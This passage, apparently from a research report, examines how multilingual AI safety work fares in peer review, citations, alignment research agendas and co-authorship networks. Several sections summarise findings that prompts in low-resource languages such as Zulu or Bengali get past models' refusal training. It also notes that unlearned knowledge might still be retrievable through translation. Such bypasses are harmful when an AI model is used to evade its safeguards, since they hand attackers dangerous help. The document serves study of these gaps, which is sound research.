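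The other three patterns are less open to this objection, since a reviewer who says that too few people speak a language isn't asking the authors to generalise. These patterns appear in 24 of 676 reviews of papers on one non-English language (3.6%) and in 3 of 12,125 reviews of English papers. One of the three, treating English as the missing standard, could hardly appear in a review of an English paper. Even so, reviewers do ask why a paper studies Sanskrit, and they almost never ask why one studies English. This seems to be the study's strongest evidence of a double standard, although it rests on about two dozen reviews that a model labelled.

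When the team swapped each paper's title and abstract for those of a random other paper, Gemini's score fell by only about four points, to 83.20. Barkhordar and colleagues think this is because reviewers usually make the paper's scope clear in their own text. It could also mean that Gemini relies partly on certain phrases and gives less weight to scope than the human annotators did. Adding the full paper lowered the score by seven points. False alarms are unlikely to explain the gap in the rates, since most of Gemini's errors were missed cases, but they are more likely for non-English papers, whose reviewers mention language more often.

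The measured rates of bias are probably too low because of how the reviews were selected. Public reviews come mostly from accepted papers, so if biased reviews get papers rejected, many of the worst cases never reach the dataset. Sharing reviews for research is also voluntary, and the reviewers who agree may be more careful than average.

### Datasets, benchmarks and safety papers

Negative bias is most common in reviews of papers that introduce datasets or benchmarks, at 2.19% of reviews, and least common in reviews of papers that propose new models, at 0.66%. Dataset and benchmark papers received about 97 of the 167 negatively biased reviews, but only 28% of all reviews. The rate for linguistic analysis papers is 2.10%, but it is based on only 286 reviews. A dataset has to be in some language, so its language is hard to overlook, whereas researchers can present a new training method as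 independent of language.

Much multilingual safety work consists of benchmarks and datasets, the type of paper that attracts the most bias. Papers on a single non-English language may be dataset papers more often than English papers are, and Barkhordar and colleagues did not separate the effects of language and contribution type. Contribution type can't fully explain the bias, though. If it did, no language group could have a bias rate above 2.19%, but the rate for papers on one non-English language is nearly five times that.

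These rates come from reviews across all of NLP, so they may not hold for safety papers. Reviewers may be kinder to a Hausa jailbreak benchmark than to a Hausa parser because safety is fashionable, or harsher because they expect a safety result to hold everywhere. Running the classifier on safety papers alone would not soon show which. The \*ACL survey found about 24 safety papers in five years that each covered a single non-English language. With three reviews each, they would yield seven or eight negatively biased reviews at the general rate, too few to tell whether reviewers treat safety papers differently from other NLP papers.

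The findings also concern NLP reviewers. Purkayastha and colleagues warn that other conferences, such as ICLR, have different ideas of what lazy thinking is. None of the reviews in LOBSTER came from the main ML venues, where alignment researchers submit more often.

### Whether papers lose their place

A biased comment can harm a paper by changing the decision, but area chairs can disregard it. The ACL 2023 chairs could examine this better than outsiders because they also had the rejected papers. Rogers and colleagues modelled whether each direct submission reached the main conference, reached Findings or was rejected, using properties such as length, contribution type and languages covered. Covering a language other than English made no significant difference (p = 0.17; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six).

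That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out an effect. Submissions on other languages received 1,167 reviews, so there were probably fewer than 400 such papers. The model also adjusted for whether authors had complained about their reviews. If biased reviews lead to both complaints and rejections, this adjustment hides part of the harm.

The acceptance rates for the conference's track on multilingual and cross-lingual NLP are consistent with this. Of its 85 direct submissions, 20.0% reached the main conference, almost the same as the 20.7% for all direct submissions, and 30.6% went to Findings, compared with 18.4% overall. Papers in the track were therefore less likely than average to be rejected from both. However, the track includes work on cross-lingual methods and excludes single-language papers submitted to other tracks, such as a Bengali dataset in the resources track.

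To improve reviews, the ACL 2023 chairs asked reviewers which languages they could judge, and matched 742 of the 1,167 reviews by language. Matched reviewers gave a soundness score of 3 or more (out of 5) 11 percentage points more often than unmatched ones, and the odds that authors would complain about a matched review were about 1.3 times lower. Unmatched reviewers reported high confidence 5 percentage points more often. The evidence on complaints is weak because the overall effect of language matching was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Matched reviewers may also have given higher scores partly because they favor work on their own language.

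Matching reviewers to papers by language requires a large and varied pool of reviewers, and the chairs recommended recruiting more speakers of different languages. That has become harder as submissions outgrow the supply of reviewers. ACL Rolling Review (2026) described a "reviewing crisis" after receiving about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record.

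## Citation counts by venue, country and language

Across NLP as a whole, citations vary a lot with the venue and the authors' country, and hardly at all with the number of languages a paper covers. Nobody seems to have measured whether multilingual safety papers get more or fewer citations than similar safety papers on English, so the best guide available is these general findings, several of which predate ChatGPT.

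### Venue

The usual reference point is Mohammad (2020), *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature*, which matched papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP research, with their Google Scholar citation counts from June 2019. The study excluded papers published after 2016 so that every paper had had time to collect citations. The remaining 26,949 papers had a median of 12 citations and a mean of 45. These figures are probably a little high because they cover only papers listed on the Google Scholar profiles of authors with at least three Anthology papers, which leaves out about a quarter of the archive and presumably more newcomers than veterans.

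Journal papers, only 2.5% of the total, had the most citations per paper, with a median of 55 and a mean of 204. Papers at the five conferences that Mohammad classes as top-tier (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, EACL and COLING) came next. Workshop papers and papers from shared tasks, which are competitions where many teams tackle the same problem, had higher medians and means than papers at the smaller conferences. Workshops and the LREC conference each produced more papers with at least ten citations than any other venue because they publish so many. A quarter of safety papers on a single non-English language appear in workshops, so they may have fewer readers than they would at ACL, but not fewer than at a minor conference.

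*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives newer figures for the large conferences. It uses citation counts, mostly from Semantic Scholar, for 60,406 long papers that seven conferences published between 2014 and 2024. The table shows the three NLP conferences and ICLR.

| Conference | Long papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Papers with more than 100 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
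| ACL | 4,965 | 32 | 98 | 21% |
| EMNLP | 7,106 | 20 | 81 | 14% |
| NAACL | 2,540 | 26 | 163 | 16% |
| ICLR | 7,691 | 35 | 230 | 27% |

Median citation counts for ICLR and ACL are close, but ICLR's mean is more than twice as high because nearly 3% of its papers have at least 1,000 citations, compared with 1.1% at ACL. A multilingual safety paper at ICLR has a better chance of being very highly cited, but the typical paper gets about as many citations at either venue. These medians may understate ICLR's lead, because it has grown faster than ACL and a larger share of its papers are recent. When Ma and colleagues counted citations over a one-year window, ICLR was consistently ahead.

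NAACL has a lower median citation count than ACL but a much higher mean. In 2019 it published the paper on BERT, a language model that much of the field went on to use. Among 2,540 papers, every 25,400 citations to one paper raise the mean by 10.

Ma and colleagues left out workshops and Findings. *Quality of ACL "Findings"*, a study by the Slovak research institute KInIT, covers Findings from 2020 to 2023, using Google Scholar counts from July 2024. It compares proceedings mainly by their h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. Findings had a lower h-index than the main proceedings of the same conference every year, by more than 30% in all cases but one, but still did about as well as respected conferences ranked one level lower. Part of the gap presumably reflects the chairs' judgement of the papers, and part may reflect lower visibility, since Findings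 papers don't usually get a talk. Citation counts alone can't separate these two causes, for Findings or for workshops.

### Number of languages

Covering more languages does not seem to bring a paper more citations, according to Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*. They used the ACL Anthology, which by then held more than 60,000 papers, and citation counts from Semantic Scholar. A program searched each paper for language names, and they assumed that a paper deals with every language it mentions. This measure is rough, since a paper may mention Finnish without using any Finnish data.

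Older papers and papers at prominent venues have more citations whatever languages they cover, so Blasi and colleagues gave each paper a percentile within its own event and year instead of comparing raw counts. A paper with more citations than 70% of those at the same workshop in 2015 scores 70, and so does an ACL paper with more citations than 70% of the others at that year's ACL.

They then fitted a regression to predict the percentile, giving each of 16 subfields its own average and its own trend as the number of languages rises. A second version added a single curve, shared by all the subfields, relating the percentile to the number of languages. If covering more languages attracted citations in general, the second version should have been better at predicting papers held out of the fit. The two versions did almost equally well, with scores that differed by 0.9 (standard error 0.6).

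This test could miss an effect common to most subfields. Both versions include trends for individual subfields, and if those trends captured the effect, the shared curve would add little. But Blasi and colleagues also plotted citations against the number of languages and report no relationship regardless of venue, year or subfield.

They conclude that researchers get "little to no additional academic reward" for working on more than one language. They do not report a penalty, which would mean that papers on many languages have fewer citations than papers on one. But the lack of a reward can still discourage people. Suppose a team can build a jailbreak benchmark in one language in a month, but needs a year and native speakers of nine more languages to extend it to ten. If either version would get 30 citations, a researcher who needs citations for a job application has little reason to build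 the larger one.

The regression would miss two kinds of disadvantage. It counts languages without distinguishing between them, so it treats a paper on Korean alone the same as one on English alone. Reviewers show far more bias against papers like the first, and whether other researchers also cite them less remains an open question. Using percentiles within each venue also removes any effect of venue. If a reviewer's prejudice pushes a Marathi paper out of ACL and into a workshop, the regression compares it only with other papers at that workshop, where it may score well with a citation count that would be low for ACL.

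Blasi and colleagues found that the estimated GDP of a language's speakers was a better predictor of how many papers the language gets than the number of speakers. They gave each language a share of its country's GDP in proportion to its speakers, so Nahuatl, which about 1.3% of Mexicans speak, gets 1.3% of Mexico's. The pattern could affect citations indirectly, because few later papers would need to cite a safety dataset in a language that few others work on. Mohammad lists small research areas among the factors that keep citation counts low.

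### Country

Many people who work on a language live where others speak it, so differences in citation counts between countries could affect multilingual safety researchers even if citing authors don't care which language a paper covers. In *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022) recorded the citations among the 71,568 papers in the ACL Anthology as of January 2022. A program inferred each paper's country from the authors' affiliations, and it was exactly right for 84.5% of the 1,000 papers the team checked by hand.

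Among the ten countries that publish the most NLP papers, the gap between the highest and lowest mean citations per paper widened from 6.31 in 2000 to 15.11 in 2021. The United States had the highest mean by a large margin, followed by the United Kingdom and Canada. The medians were much closer together, at 6 for the United States and 3 for India in 2021.

A few highly cited papers can produce this pattern. Suppose one country's five papers have 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 citations, and another's have 2, 4, 6, 8 and 100. The medians are 3 and 6, but the means are 4 and 24. If the last paper had 10 citations instead of 100, the second country's median would still be 6, but its mean would fall to 6. Most of the difference in means comes from that one paper. For someone writing an ordinary paper, the medians are the better guide to how many citations to expect, and the United States median is still twice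 India's.

The growing gap is less alarming than it looks, because citations accumulate. The means for 2021 include two more decades of citing papers than those for 2000, and, as with the counts of safety papers, growth alone can widen a gap. Rungta and colleagues also measured how evenly each country's authors spread their references over the ten countries, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a perfectly even spread and approaches 1 as the references concentrate on one country. The average fell from 0.60 in 2000 to 0.39 in 2021, so references became more evenly spread.

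Venue and subject don't explain the differences. At all 13 venues in the study, the median American paper had more citations than the venue's overall median, while the median Chinese paper and the median Indian paper had fewer. Within sentiment analysis, 82 American papers had a median of 7 citations and 65 Chinese papers a median of 4. The gaps were similar for two other topics on which the two countries had published comparable numbers of papers. The study doesn't look for causes, but national citation habits may partly explain the gaps. Authors in each of the ten countries cite papers from their own country more than those from any other, which gives authors in a large national research community a larger audience.

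The gap between the most and least cited of the ten countries grew from about 3.5 citations per paper one or two years after publication to about 23 after 15 years. Most multilingual safety papers date from 2023 or later, so if their citations follow this pattern, differences by country would still be small.

These results have limits for multilingual safety. Rungta and colleagues counted only citations from one Anthology paper to another, which excludes papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the security conferences, and all other alignment work published outside the Anthology. Authors in Africa, South America and South-East Asia together wrote 3.7% of the papers, and no country from those regions is among the ten compared, so the comparison doesn't cover teams in Lagos or Jakarta. An author's country is also a poor proxy for the language studied, since many NLP researchers in India work on English.

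Countries rank differently in newer data on AI research in general. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used data from OpenAlex, a free database of research, and found that Chinese AI papers have had more citations on average than American ones since about 2019. For 2025 the averages are about 38 and 15, but 38 is suspiciously high for papers less than a year old, and Hung treats the 2025 figures as provisional. OpenAlex also has author affiliations for only about half of AI publications. Still, the change may be real, and the low position of Chinese papers in the Anthology up to 2021 may not hold for current work. India has not had a similar rise. Among the countries Hung compared, it accounts for about 13% of AI papers but only 8% of the highly cited ones.

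*Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 papers on bias in AI, is closer in subject to safety. It found no significant relationship between how many papers a country publishes and the median number of citations they get (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relationship). Only 11 countries had enough papers to include, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The result is mild evidence against the idea that countries that publish few papers necessarily produce little-cited work.

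### Money and computing power

Some of the apparent difference between countries may be a difference in resources. Liang and Yu (2025), in *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP*, compared "high-resource" and "low-resource" teams in NLP papers from 2010 to 2022. These terms refer to the teams' money and computing power, not the languages they study, so a team at a rich American university that studies Hausa is a high-resource team working on a low-resource language.

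Few institutions publish what they spend on AI research, so Liang and Yu estimated it. They trained a model on a survey of American universities' spending on computer science and applied it to every institution with authors in their data. They count the top 10% of institutions as high-resource and the rest as low-resource, and classify each team by its members' highest-spending institution. The estimates are shaky because the model accounts for 41% of the variation in spending among universities outside its training data, and its most important input is the number of citations an institution has received. Using these categories to show that rich teams get more citations would therefore be partly circular.

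Liang and Yu found that high-resource teams publish more on growing topics, such as language models and text generation, while low-resource teams publish more on declining ones. The declining topics include datasets and evaluation, a category that would cover many multilingual safety benchmarks. But the data end in 2022, before most of those benchmarks existed, and interest in testing chatbots has grown since.

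The study also used a language model to classify each citation's purpose from the sentence around it. About half gave background, and about a third showed that the citing authors had used the earlier paper's method, data or software. Such use has fallen in NLP overall, and about four times as fast when low-resource teams cite high-resource ones. Liang and Yu think that poorer teams increasingly can't afford to build on the work of richer ones. That is plausible, but their regressions explain at most 2.3% of the variation between papers.

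For multilingual safety papers, distinguishing between kinds of citation may be more useful than tracking the trend in citation counts, because it separates teams that run their models on a Bengali jailbreak dataset from teams that only mention it.

The study doesn't report how many citations each group of teams receives. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more. This could help the minority of multilingual safety researchers who work at or with AI companies, as the team behind the \*ACL survey did.

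### Multilingual safety papers

Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar show citation counts for every well-known multilingual safety paper, but nobody seems to have published a comparison with similar English-only papers, and the counts are hard to interpret without one. A useful comparison would take all its counts from the same index on the same day, and match each paper with English-only safety papers of the same type published in the same months.

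Citation comparisons can change with the publication year and the index used. When KInIT collected its data, papers at EMNLP 2020 had 73 citations on average and papers at EMNLP 2021 had 41, so comparing a 2020 paper with the 2021 average could make it look nearly twice as successful as it is. Google Scholar includes citations from preprints and theses, whereas a count within the ACL Anthology excludes citations from outside it. The difference could be especially large in safety research, where so much work appears as preprints.

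Two of the best-known papers are nearly matched. Yong, Menghini and Bach posted *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* on 3 October 2023, and Yue Deng and three colleagues posted *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) a week later. Both concern multilingual jailbreaks, but the first is the prize-winning workshop paper and the second appeared in the main conference at ICLR. If the workshop paper has more citations, that would show that a workshop need not hold a paper back, but not whether workshops usually do, because the two papers differ in other ways. For example, the preprint server arXiv lists the first under computer security and machine learning as well as language, and the second only under language. Security researchers who browse their own section for new papers would have seen only the first.

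Even from complete citation counts for the famous multilingual safety papers, we would learn little about the rest, because the famous ones are famous partly for being highly cited. Mohammad's slides on the 2020 study show that citations in NLP are very unequal. Of every 100 papers, about eight or nine have more than 100 citations, while 25 have four or fewer. People who read the safety literature keep seeing the highly cited papers and may never hear of the rarely cited ones. The typical multilingual safety paper could have 5 citations or 50, and the success of *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* would be compatible with either.

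A fairer test would start from a list of papers chosen without regard to citations, such as the one in the \*ACL survey. Each paper could get a citation percentile within its year and venue, as in the study by Blasi and colleagues, but with papers on a single non-English language as a separate group. Most of the papers date from 2024, when 35 covered languages other than English and 118 covered only English. If language made no difference, a randomly chosen non-English paper would have more citations than a randomly chosen English one half the time. With groups this small, though, chance could easily move the measured figure to anywhere between 39% and 61%, so a penalty or advantage within that range could go undetected until later years add more papers.

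## Whether central alignment documents cite multilingual work

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often alignment researchers cite multilingual safety papers, and citation totals can't show this. The nearest thing is a sentence in the \*ACL survey, where Yong and colleagues write that recent catalogues of open problems in language model safety concentrate on threats found in English-language models, "often overlooking multilingual aspects". They name three catalogues and give no figures. Of the two that come largely from alignment researchers, one cites two well-known papers on multilingual jailbreaks, in at least four of its sections, and the other cites no multilingual safety work.

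### Two catalogues and their reference lists

Researchers write catalogues of open problems to steer other people's work, so inclusion in one is a better sign of standing than a passing citation in an ordinary paper. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) set out 18 challenges and 214 research questions. Most of the questions are big enough for a dissertation, and the team hopes newcomers will pick from them. They call a system aligned when it is trying to behave as its developer intends, which is much how core alignment researchers use the word.

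The other catalogue, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), is narrower. It covers methods for making a trained model forget something, such as how to synthesise a chemical weapon. Fazl Barez, who led the project, thanks Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Kidd of the alignment training programme MATS for funding, so the paper clearly belongs to the alignment community. The third catalogue on the survey's list, by Hervé Debar and four colleagues, is about the security of language models, so it is weaker evidence of what alignment researchers read.

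The table counts a reference only if the work is mainly about safety in languages other than English. It leaves out general jailbreak studies that include translation as one of many techniques.

| Catalogue | Subject | References | Mainly about safety in other languages | What those citations do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Alignment and safety of language models | About 1,000 | At least 2 | Mostly give examples of a failure; one passage also leads to a research question |
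| Barez and colleagues | Unlearning | 162 | 0 | None |

Anwar and colleagues cite ten works for the different forms a jailbreak can take, and one is about languages. That is a fairer comparison than two references in about 1,000, because most of the full list has nothing to do with jailbreaks. It also covers employment, warfare, regulation and how neural networks represent concepts.

### Languages among 214 research questions

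Anwar and colleagues cite two multilingual papers, both only six months old when their catalogue appeared. They cite *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* at least four times and *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, by Deng and three colleagues, at least twice.

The most useful of these citations comes in an explanation of why jailbreaks work. Developers train a model's safety behaviour on a much narrower range of text than the model first learned from, so a model may have learned Zulu from the web but seen few refusals in Zulu. Anwar and colleagues give low-resource languages as an example of this gap, alongside requests written in code, and include languages again in a diagram of jailbreak methods. They use the multilingual papers as evidence that safety training fails to generalise, a problem close to the centre of alignment research.

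Anwar and colleagues write that biased output is often much more prominent in low-resource languages, and cite the GPT-4 jailbreak paper for it. This citation is looser, because the paper tested whether GPT-4 would comply with harmful requests, not whether its output was biased.

Their longest passage on languages is in a section on the economies of developing countries. In one paragraph they cite nine works, on models' weaker performance in low-resource languages, their tendency to "think" in English, and the price of using them, which for ChatGPT can be up to 15 times higher in some languages. They also warn of "severe safety and security implications" if a model aligned in English is less well aligned in other languages, citing both jailbreak papers. The paragraph leads to question 180, on how to make language models support all the world's languages equally.

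The catalogue includes languages among its research problems, but as a matter of fair access. Question 117, one of those on jailbreaks, is whether robustness to one type of attack transfers to others. A study across languages could help answer it, but the question doesn't mention languages. The catalogue's stated limitations include a bias towards the United States, Europe and China in some sections, but nothing about language.

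This catalogue does discuss languages, but only in a few sentences out of roughly 100 pages, so the claim that such catalogues overlook them is more accurate if it means that they get little space. Two of the survey's authors had written the jailbreak paper that the catalogue cites most often on the subject, so this was presumably their complaint. The catalogue's coverage would look slightly better under a broader counting rule, because its references include work on cross-cultural differences in models' values and on fairness research in India, which some readers would class with multilingual safety.

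### No multilingual citations in work on unlearning

The claim holds for Barez and colleagues, whose reference list has 162 entries, three of them duplicates. None is mainly about safety in languages other than English. Unfamiliarity with the venues can't explain this, because the list includes 19 papers from \*ACL conferences, nine of them in Findings. It also includes a LessWrong post, an Alignment Forum post and a paper from the 2023 SoLaR workshop, where *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* won a prize.

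Unlearning gives alignment documents good reason to cite multilingual work. One document lists five things to check after unlearning, including whether the forgetting extends to other ways of expressing the same knowledge. Translation is an obvious case. Suppose a developer uses English documents to train a model to forget a synthesis route. If the model then claims ignorance in English but describes the route in Swahili, an attacker with a translation tool can still get it.

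Another of the five is whether the model keeps its harmless abilities. To test this, Barez and colleagues point to standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a general knowledge test in English. A method that ruined a model's Hindi but left its English intact would pass MMLU. They also discuss jailbreaks, and could have cited the two 2023 papers there without having to argue that they were relevant to unlearning.

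At least some of the team probably knew of those papers, because Stephen Casper, Philip Torr, David Krueger and Jose Hernandez-Orallo co-wrote both catalogues. But according to the paper's contribution statement, Barez wrote most of the text on unlearning, and Casper, Krueger and Hernandez-Orallo gave feedback. People giving feedback on a draft are more likely to correct what is there than to notice a missing topic.

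### How other documents might change the picture

Yong and colleagues seem to have picked their catalogues as examples. Two documents that critics singled out for a fault are not a random sample, and choosing other documents could shift the result in either direction.

International reports probably do better at citing multilingual work. In their survey, Yong and colleagues cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by governments, as one of six works that support their concern about blind spots in other languages. This suggests that they don't see the report as part of the problem.

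The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference in April 2025, also has contributors from both communities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, who run safety organisations in California. It also lists Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national programme that builds models for South-East Asian languages, and Zhang Wenxuan of a Singapore university, who appears to be a co-author of the multilingual jailbreak paper led by Deng. Being listed doesn't prove that anyone got languages into the text, but it is a kind of influence that reference lists don't show.

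The labs' own agendas would probably cite less multilingual work, since they are narrower by design. Anthropic's alignment team made its list of recommended directions by asking its members to describe problems they thought important. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* says in its introduction that the list is not comprehensive, so a topic's absence is weak evidence that the team rejected it.

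Adding documents would also add less evidence than it seems, because they draw on each other and share authors. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) synthesizes earlier work, including the International AI Safety Report, the catalogue by Anwar and colleagues, and agendas from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Casper, an author of both catalogues, also worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Samuel Albanie advised on the first catalogue and is an author of Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda. If the same dozen people don't follow multilingual work, several documents may omit it for that one reason.

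A reader whose team's work appears in Arb's yearly map, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, commented that three of the team's listed outputs had working links but invented titles, and that a listed critique had a placeholder instead of a link. The reader suspected that a language model was responsible. Anyone counting multilingual papers in the review would have to open every link, and an omission might result more from a program's summary than from a researcher's judgement.

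A better test would use a random sample of core alignment papers instead of famous documents. The sample would need to be fairly large, because even if none of 60 papers cited any multilingual safety work, the true share that do could still be as high as about 5%. The papers would also need sorting by topic, because a paper on jailbreaks has more reason to cite a study of Bengali prompts than a paper on sabotage by AI agents does.

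### Supporting and critical citations

Most of the citations in the first catalogue are approving but don't engage closely with the cited work. Anwar and colleagues, for example, treat the GPT-4 jailbreak paper's finding as established and use it to illustrate a point, without repeating the experiment or building on its data. The paper that introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark for judging jailbreaks, cites the same study critically, because its reported success rate overstated how useful the model's answers were to an attacker.

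The critics arguably gave the study more attention than Anwar and colleagues did. Critical citations can lower a paper's reputation, but they also show that people outside multilingual research thought its result important enough to check. The dispute is over how to score a jailbreak, a problem that affects English studies too.

Multilingual safety papers cite English-language work more often than the reverse. *Minionese* (July 2026), a multilingual safety benchmark and study, treats AdvBench, an English collection of harmful requests, as the foundation for later multilingual studies. It credits English benchmarks with rigorous standards but complains that they leave the multilingual side "underspecified". Researchers presenting a new multilingual benchmark have a reason to make that criticism. Even so, the imbalance is clear, because a multilingual jailbreak study can hardly avoid citing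 the English work whose prompts it translates, while an English study can ignore the translations without any reviewer noticing.

### System reports and government testing

Research can also change what developers do without being cited. For example, an engineer who reads about jailbreaks in Zulu may add Zulu prompts to a company's tests.

Yong and colleagues examined the top models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. For 24 of them, the developer had published a system report, which describes how it trained and tested the model. Of these 24 models, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 had reports that described safety training and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) in several languages. The reports for at least 15 of the 20 multilingual models therefore did not describe such work.

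That count is from May 2025 and covers what developers reported, which may be less than they did. The best models' perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* suggest that some companies have since put real effort into other languages. Repeating the count for current models would be worthwhile.

The number of languages tested matters as much as whether a report mentions them. Meta's report on Llama 3 gave red-teaming results for eight languages, six of which have plenty of text available. Because Meta lets anyone download and modify the model, other developers have adapted it to languages outside the eight, such as Indonesian. Yong and colleagues observe that developers mostly red-team in the languages used in later stages of training. A model also picks up other languages from stray text in its initial training data, and its safeguards may be weakest there. Yong and colleagues would like developers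 to publish a warning for any language in which they have done no safety training.

A report that gives only an average across many languages can hide a failure in one of them. Yong and colleagues showed this with the ten-language results that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, by listing each model's score in its worst language alongside its average. The scores are percentages of safe answers.

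| Model | Average over languages tested | Worst language |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.2 | 70.1 |
| Llama 2 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 |

Of the four models, ChatGPT has the highest average safety rate, but PaLM 2 is the safest when each model is judged by its worst language. Vicuna gave safe answers to 94% of the English prompts and 18.4% of the Bengali ones, so its average of 69.3% would badly mislead someone using it in Bengali. These models are long out of date, but a single multilingual figure in a current report can hide the same kind of gap.

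Governments have addressed multilingual safety more directly than alignment catalogues have. Singapore's AI safety institute led the joint exercise behind *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the 2026 study that found slightly weaker safeguards outside English. Testers from several countries, including Kenya, Japan and the United Kingdom, tried two openly available models in ten languages. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading AI companies voluntarily committed to strengthening multilingual evaluation.

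The research papers probably did not prompt all of this. Singapore has four official languages, and India's government would want models to work safely in Hindi and Tamil even if no one had published a jailbreak in either language. The testing does show that officials regard language coverage as part of AI safety, which gives multilingual work a form of standing, though not among alignment researchers.

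### A different question, or neglect

Alignment researchers can reasonably defend citing little of this work by saying that they study a different problem. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* aims to reduce the risk of catastrophes from future systems, such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control. A study of how GPT-4 handled Zulu in 2023 is of little use to someone designing a way to catch a model that sabotages its own oversight. On this view, alignment documents leave out multilingual safety papers for the same reason they leave out papers on medical chatbots.

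The shrinking gap between languages strengthens the defence, because many alignment researchers choose problems that they expect to get worse as models become more capable. There is also some evidence that safety training is largely shared between languages inside the network. *Minionese* describes a 2025 experiment in which training that damaged a model's safeguards in one language also damaged them in others, with only about 20% of the model's weights involved. If the mechanisms are mostly common to all languages, English experiments may be enough to study them.

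But some alignment work has a broader aim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for two kinds of risk, misalignment and misuse. The strategy against misuse includes monitoring and model safeguards to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would use them to do harm. Attackers can choose which language to write in, so these safeguards are only as effective as they are in the least protected language that the model handles well enough to be useful.

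Alignment researchers already worry that a model will carry its abilities into a new situation but not its safety training. Testing models in different languages is also an easy way to study this problem. The failure has already happened with low-resource languages, and anyone with a translation tool can reproduce it. The machinery that models share across languages also has limits. In another experiment described in *Minionese*, fine-tuning a model on entirely harmless text in a new low-resource language undid its safeguards. A third experiment found that the internal refusal signal works across languages, but that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English.

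No one can yet fully explain why some safety training transfers across languages and some doesn't. Yong and colleagues note that training against toxic and biased output often transfers, while training to refuse harmful requests does not. They propose investigating why by reverse-engineering the network and tracing its behaviour back to particular training examples, both established methods in alignment research.

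If alignment researchers are simply asking a different question, they should ignore multilingual work in papers on scheming and oversight but cite it in papers on jailbreaks, misuse and how safety training generalises. If they are neglecting multilingual work, they should ignore it in both groups of papers. The catalogue by Anwar and colleagues fits the first explanation, because they used multilingual evidence when discussing how safety training generalises. The one by Barez and colleagues fits the second, because they asked whether forgetting carries over to other forms of expression but never mentioned translation.

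Work on scheming studies a different question, which probably explains most of its lack of multilingual citations. Even a sympathetic author would struggle to find a reason to cite a Hausa jailbreak benchmark there. That doesn't explain the missing citations in work on unlearning, which look like an oversight, though this is a single case and the authors may not have thought of languages.

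## Who writes papers with whom

Two studies have mapped who writes papers together in AI safety. In the larger one, Roytburg and Miller compared AI safety researchers with AI ethics researchers at twelve conferences. In the other, social science PhD students at Columbia University mapped co-authorship across 200 papers that practitioners treat as the field's canon. Neither team looked separately at researchers who work on languages other than English, so what the results mean for them depends on how each team chose and sorted its papers.

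### How a paper counts as safety or ethics

AI safety researchers concentrate on controlling powerful systems, while AI ethics researchers concentrate on fairness and the harm that AI already does. According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers argue that worry about unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now, and safety researchers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Multilingual safety research overlaps with both fields, since a single benchmark may cover jailbreaks and ethnic slurs.

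Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442. Each paper's score is its number of safety matches divided by its total matches. Papers that score 1 are "pure" safety papers, those that score 0 are "pure" ethics papers, and the rest are "mixed".

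A paper on toxic output in Bengali that uses two terms from the safety list ("red teaming" and "guardrails") and three from the ethics list ("hate speech", "stereotyping" and "gender bias") would score 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. That puts it in the mixed class, which holds only 9.5% of the papers. A paper on jailbreaks in Zulu that uses no ethics terms would score 1, the same as a paper on scheming. "Safety" here is much broader than core alignment research, so a high score doesn't mean that an author works closer to it.

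The language model kept 98% of the ICLR papers that matched a keyword but only 35% of those from the \*ACL venues. Most of that difference probably comes from loose keywords such as "testing" and "validation", which match many NLP papers unrelated to safety. But the model's instructions also excluded dataset papers with no new contribution to safety or ethics, and much multilingual safety work consists of datasets. Even so, \*ACL papers make up a third of the final 6,442, so the network should include many authors who do multilingual work.

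### How far apart the two groups are

The author network covers the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers, and each person's score combines the scores of their papers. Its homophily, the share of links that stay within a group, is 83.1%, compared with about 51% if the same people had paired up at random. Homophily is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the groups counts against each group separately but only once in the total. For every 100 links between the groups, there are about 277 between safety researchers and 214 between ethics researchers, so the shares are 277 out of 377 for safety, 214 out of 314 for ethics, and 491 out of 591 overall.

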